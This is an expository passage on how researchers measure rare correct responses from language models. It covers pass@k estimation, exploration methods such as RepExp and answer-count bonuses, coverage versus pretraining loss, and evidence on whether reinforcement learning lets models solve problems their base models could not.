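
An experiment can measure how rare good responses are under a particular model, or whether one method needs fewer samples or scores than another. It can't prove a lower bound for all algorithms, because an algorithm that nobody tested might do better. A method that succeeds with few samples or scores on a benchmark doesn't refute a worst-case bound either, since the benchmark may be much easier than the worst case.

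### From pass@k to waiting times

Most experiments report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a question is correct. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the measure first appeared with HumanEval, a programming benchmark. For a single question, pass@k follows the waiting-time formula for independent draws, so plotting it against k shows roughly how many responses a learner must sample to get a correct one.

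To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n responses and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that k of the n responses, picked at random, include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct responses out of 100, the estimated pass@10 is 19%.

If all n responses are wrong, the estimate is zero for every k, although p may not be. At 95% confidence, 64 failures rule out only success probabilities above 4.6%. After 128 failures the limit is 2.3%, and after 1,024 it is 0.29%. When a model never solves a question in an experiment, we therefore can't tell whether it would need a few dozen more draws or a billion.

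### How averages hide the hardest questions

Benchmarks report pass@k averaged over many questions. Suppose a model has a 10⁻² chance per sample of answering each question in one half correctly, and a 10⁻⁵ chance for each question in the other half.

| k | Average pass@k |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.317 |
| 500 | 0.499 |
| 1,000 | 0.505 |
| 2,000 | 0.510 |
| 10,000 | 0.548 |
| 100,000 | 0.816 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 |

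The curve looks flat between 500 and 2,000 samples, so a researcher who stopped there might conclude that the model can't solve the other half.

Questions in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density of per-sample success probabilities p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, the share of questions still unsolved after k samples falls like k^(−α). At α = 0.3, halving that share takes about ten times as many samples. If α is at most 1 and the density keeps this form all the way to zero, the average of 1/p over questions is infinite. This average is C_base, the coverage measure that Huang and colleagues use for policy-gradient training. A benchmark with a few hundred questions is too small to show whether the density keeps this form all the way to zero.

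Guessing also raises pass@k when k is large. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because flawed reasoning has more chances to reach the right answer as k grows. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a pass@1,024 of 64%. A proof checker such as Lean largely avoids this problem because it checks the whole argument.

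The number of samples needed also depends on the sampling settings. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) treats a question's success probability as a function of temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Another setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens at each step. If it removes a token that every good response needs, no number of samples will produce a good response.

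Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* that sampling settings can make a method look better than it is. They repeated an earlier test of a method that first asks a model for useful concepts and then for answers based on them. The original comparison sampled ordinary answers with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. With a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, the method's advantage disappeared for nearly all of 25 pairs of Qwen2.5 models.

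### Success rates below one percent

Labiad and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) for the finding that performance improves with the number of samples. To test this on questions where a model at first appears to fail completely, they collected 1,000 mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts, then drew 1,280 new answers to each. On average, a new set of 128 answers per problem solved about 19.5% of the problems.

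In the main test, which used another 128 answers per problem, the average success rate was 0.23%. If every problem had this rate, 128 attempts would solve about 25% of them. The measured share was 19%, which is lower because the rate varies between problems. Many problems must be much harder than the average, though the experiment can't measure how much harder.

The same questions are often hard for different models. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) groups physics problems by the mechanism they involve and measures pass@64 for each mechanism. When the mechanisms are ranked by pass@64, the rankings for Qwen3-8B and Ministral 3 8B have a correlation of 0.78. Qwen3.5-27B solved no problems for five of the mechanisms, and the 9-billion-parameter version solved none for three of those five. Switching to another base model may therefore help less than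 it would if the models' weaknesses were unrelated.

These experiments used small and medium-sized open models. The strongest current systems would probably succeed much more often on the same questions, so measuring rare successes with them would require harder questions.

### Choosing which responses to score

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* tests whether a model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text, can identify responses worth scoring. The method, RepExp, is a simplified relative of SpannerSampling. For each question it works as follows:

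1. Draw a pool of 6,400 responses from the base model, or 8,192 for questions from AIME 2025.
2. Average the last layer's hidden states over each response and compress the result to 512 numbers.
3. Pick one response at random, then repeatedly add the response whose vector is most novel compared with those already picked.
4. Submit the selected responses to the judge.

The comparison method picks responses at random from the same pool. The tests covered school and competition mathematics, short Python programs and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% on four of the five tasks. For Phi-4 on the hardest Game of 24 questions, RepExp needed about a third as many scores as random selection.

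RepExp depends on the quality of the hidden states. The strongest models almost always benefited from it, but it didn't help Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and sometimes made its results worse. It also didn't help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, perhaps because incoherent responses looked novel.

The largest gain was in generating protein sequences. The researchers drew 2,048 sequences for each prompt and counted a sequence as plausible if a structure-prediction model gave it high confidence scores. Random selection needed 240.3 checks on average to find a plausible sequence, and RepExp needed 6.7. Real checks require laboratory work, and no laboratory tested these sequences, so the result only shows a reduction in simulated checks.

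None of this reduces the number of sampling calls. RepExp draws the whole pool of 6,400 responses per question before it selects any, which comes to 32 million responses for the 5,000 test questions in the MATH benchmark. If a good response has probability 10⁻⁵, a pool of that size has only about a 6% chance of containing one, and no selection rule can find a good response in a pool that has none. According to the paper, selection is no more computationally efficient than ordinary sampling.

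A second version changes how the model generates responses by raising, at each step, the scores of tokens that would move the hidden state in a direction that earlier responses haven't covered. The test used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 hard MATH questions, all of which GPT-4o mini had solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. This version solved fewer questions than ordinary sampling with small budgets, but more with budgets above roughly 512 to 640 responses. At those larger budgets, it needs fewer complete responses to solve the same number of questions, but every token requires at least one extra pass through the network, so the total computation may not fall.

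### Novelty bonuses during training

RepExp can also add a bonus for novel hidden states to the reward in GRPO training. After such training, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct reached the same success rate on AIME 2024 with 80 samples as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. The ordinary GRPO model did better than the base model with few samples but worse with many, and the bonus prevented most of this loss. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the researchers used them both to choose a version of the model and to test it, so the results may be better than they would be on new questions.

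The bonus doesn't help the model find a first correct response. The researchers switched it off whenever all responses to a question were wrong, because they found that it hurt performance in those cases. The efficiency gain is also measured only on samples from the finished model and excludes those used in training.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compares training with plain sampling more directly. A training run that draws 16 responses per question in each pass has drawn 160 per question after ten passes, so the paper compares the questions solved by that point in training with those the base model solves in 160 responses. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 7,500 questions from MATH and 3,840 from DAPO, a harder collection.

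The model being trained solved new questions faster than the base model at first but eventually fell behind. A question with no correct responses produces no gradient, but training on other questions still changes the model's answers to it because all questions share the same weights. As the model became more certain about questions it had solved, it also gave fewer different answers to those it hadn't. Huang and colleagues' theorem on coverage collapse needs partial credit when there is a single prompt, but here training on many prompts reduced diversity with rewards of only 0 and 1.

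Song and colleagues tested two remedies based on final answers, which are far easier to count than complete responses. The base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples. UCB-Con gives each answer a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given it, and subtracts a constant so that common answers receive a penalty. Batch penalises repeated answers within the current batch. The next table gives pass@32 on separate test questions at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

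| Model and training questions | Ordinary GRPO | UCB-Con | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 0.395 | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| Llama, DAPO | 0.362 | 0.393 | 0.410 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.593 | 0.578 | 0.610 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 0.580 | 0.589 | 0.594 |

Most of this advantage comes from avoiding a late decline. At its best point during training, ordinary GRPO reached 0.465, 0.474, 0.634 and 0.627 in the same four settings. Batch reached nearly the same values: 0.467, 0.469, 0.629 and 0.631. A developer who stopped training early would gain little in pass@32 from Batch.

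Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that the base model had failed in all 512 attempts. The bonuses increased the number of training questions solved, but training on this set did not meaningfully improve performance on the test questions.

Their theoretical model helps explain why counting answers has limited value when successes are very rare. Suppose a learner picks reasoning paths at random, and a fraction p of them lead to the right answer. If it avoids the share ρ of paths that lead to wrong answers it has already seen, its chance of success per draw rises to p/(1 − ρ). With p = 10⁻⁶, avoiding 90% of paths reduces the expected number of draws from a million to 100,000. To reduce it to 1,000, the learner would have to avoid 99.9%.

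### Does pretraining loss predict coverage?

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, which measures how well the model predicts the next token. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) argues that a different measure, the coverage profile, predicts success under repeated sampling. The coverage profile is the share of responses from the data distribution that are at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. Unlike C_cov, it allows a few responses to be extremely rare under the model.

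An example shows how lower loss can come with worse coverage. Suppose each prompt has one right response, A for 90% of prompts and B for the rest, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

| Model's probabilities for A and B | KL divergence from the data | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The second model predicts the data better and answers more questions on the first attempt, but it solves fewer within five attempts. With N = 5, the coverage profile is zero for the first model and 10% for the second, because the second model gives B less than a fifth of its true probability on the prompts where B is right.

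Chen and colleagues observed this pattern in a small transformer that they trained to find paths through graphs. The training data contained two kinds of graph, in a ratio of nine to one, that had opposite rules for choosing the path. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence from the data fell steadily, while coverage improved and then got worse as the model did worse on the less common kind. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

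A separate test varied the length of the paths. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while coverage stayed about the same. In general, for N of at least e (about 2.72), the coverage profile is at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e). If the divergence is 50, this bound guarantees a profile below one half only when N exceeds e¹⁰¹, so it can greatly overestimate the profile for long responses.

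These experiments show that loss can be a poor guide to coverage, but they used only synthetic tasks and small networks. Nobody can calculate an ordinary language model's coverage profile exactly, because the true data distribution is unknown. Chen and colleagues propose choosing between saved versions of a model by comparing the probabilities they assign to real examples. In the graph task, this method picked better versions for repeated sampling than selecting for the lowest KL divergence did.

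### Successes missing from the base model's samples

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every string of tokens a non-zero probability, so the useful question is what it can solve with a large but finite number of samples.

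Several results suggest that training mostly makes a model produce correct answers more often on problems it could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but answered correctly after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* likewise found that training Qwen3-8B rarely helped with mechanisms that the base model had never solved in 64 samples.

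In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem out of 30. *What Broke & Why* interprets the drop as a loss of diversity, but a single problem is weak evidence for that.

Other experiments found successes that the starting model's samples didn't contain:

| Experiment | Samples per problem | Solved only after training | Solved only before |
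|---|---|---|---|
| A 27-billion-parameter model writing program specifications | 256 | 33 | 1 |
| A search agent answering comparison questions | 64 | 5 | 1 |

The specification experiment, from *AuXSpec* (2026), is the stronger of the two. The model solved 85.7% of problems within 256 samples before reinforcement learning and 88.2% within eight samples afterwards. But the gap between the two models was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier model might solve more of the 33 problems with a larger budget. At 95% confidence, 256 failures on a problem are consistent with a success probability of up to 1.2% per sample.

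*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the search-agent result. On those questions, imitating expert solutions gained five problems and lost two, nearly as good a result as reinforcement learning's. On another set of questions, reinforcement learning gained five and lost one, while imitation gained three and lost seven.

*KARL* (2026) found that a trained search agent scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with 16, and interpreted this as learning beyond what the base model knew. Sixteen attempts are too few to support that conclusion. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and training could raise that rate without teaching the model anything new.

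### Learning rare solutions from easier problems

Theorem 2.1, the lower bound on sampling calls, uses a single prompt where failed samples give no information about which responses to try next. Real training sets contain many related problems, and what the model learns on an easy one can change its chances on a hard one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses large-k sampling to sort problems into those a model can already solve, those it barely solves, and those it never solves. Ordinary training gets no signal from the last group, so progress on those problems has to come from another source.

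In the clearest example, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols according to known rules, so they could check every step. The model then had to reduce a string to a single target symbol using at most 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time fitted within this limit on the easiest problems. On harder problems, the model had to combine several rules into one valid step, something its original training data never demonstrated.

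The base model solved none of the 16 problems in either of the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. If all problems in a group had the same success probability, more than 16,000 failures would put that probability below about 0.02%. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems from both groups within 16 attempts.

Training included no problems from these two groups. Sixty percent of the training problems were solvable one rule at a time, and the rest exceeded the limit by one or two steps. The base model solved half of the easiest test problems within 64 attempts, so training had successes to start from. Combined steps became common only after thousands of updates, and the model then reused them on harder problems.

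The model could therefore practise one unlikely step at a time, as in the theory of curricula, instead of needing several at once. This relies on structure that the problems share, so it doesn't contradict a lower bound for problems without that structure.

Failed responses were also informative in this experiment. An alternative method trained only on successful responses and copied every step in them, including invalid shortcuts that happened to do no harm. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failed responses, so it removed many of these shortcuts. The alternative improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off.

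The base model's training had effects that the success rate alone might not reveal. When the original data rarely contained several reductions in a row, the model never reliably learned to combine them. Adding more reductions without placing them in sequence didn't help.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. They first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, then applied reinforcement learning. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. Every success used at least one valid combined step. On seven of nine test circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a simplification that training had never shown or required.

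Labiad and colleagues also use related problems, but they train a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints. It proposes up to ten ideas for each problem, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then tries to solve the problem using those ideas. The smaller model's reward depends on how often the larger one succeeds. They trained it on 10,776 problems that the larger model solved less than 5% of the time, and tested it on the 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed 128 times.

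| Source of hints | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 19.0% |
| Ten fixed, general hints | 0.32% | 22.6% |
| The 7-billion-parameter model before training | 0.77% | 28.9% |
| The same model after training | 2.18% | 39.2% |

Hints written for a different problem gave a pass@128 of only 23.9%, so most of the gain came from the hints' content. Only 0.44% of the hints contained the answer. The improvement was uneven across problems. If every problem had a success rate of 2.18%, 128 attempts on each would solve 94% of them, but more than 60% remained unsolved.

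The method reduces the number of samples each new problem needs, but training requires many samples first. Each training problem required 1,024 answers from the larger model, so 200 batches of 64 problems required about 13 million answers. The same number would allow about 13,000 direct attempts at each of the 1,000 test problems. The training can still be worthwhile if developers reuse the hints model widely. Without further training, the hints model also raised the pass@128 of Llama-3.3-70B on the same problems from 26.2% to 34.3%.
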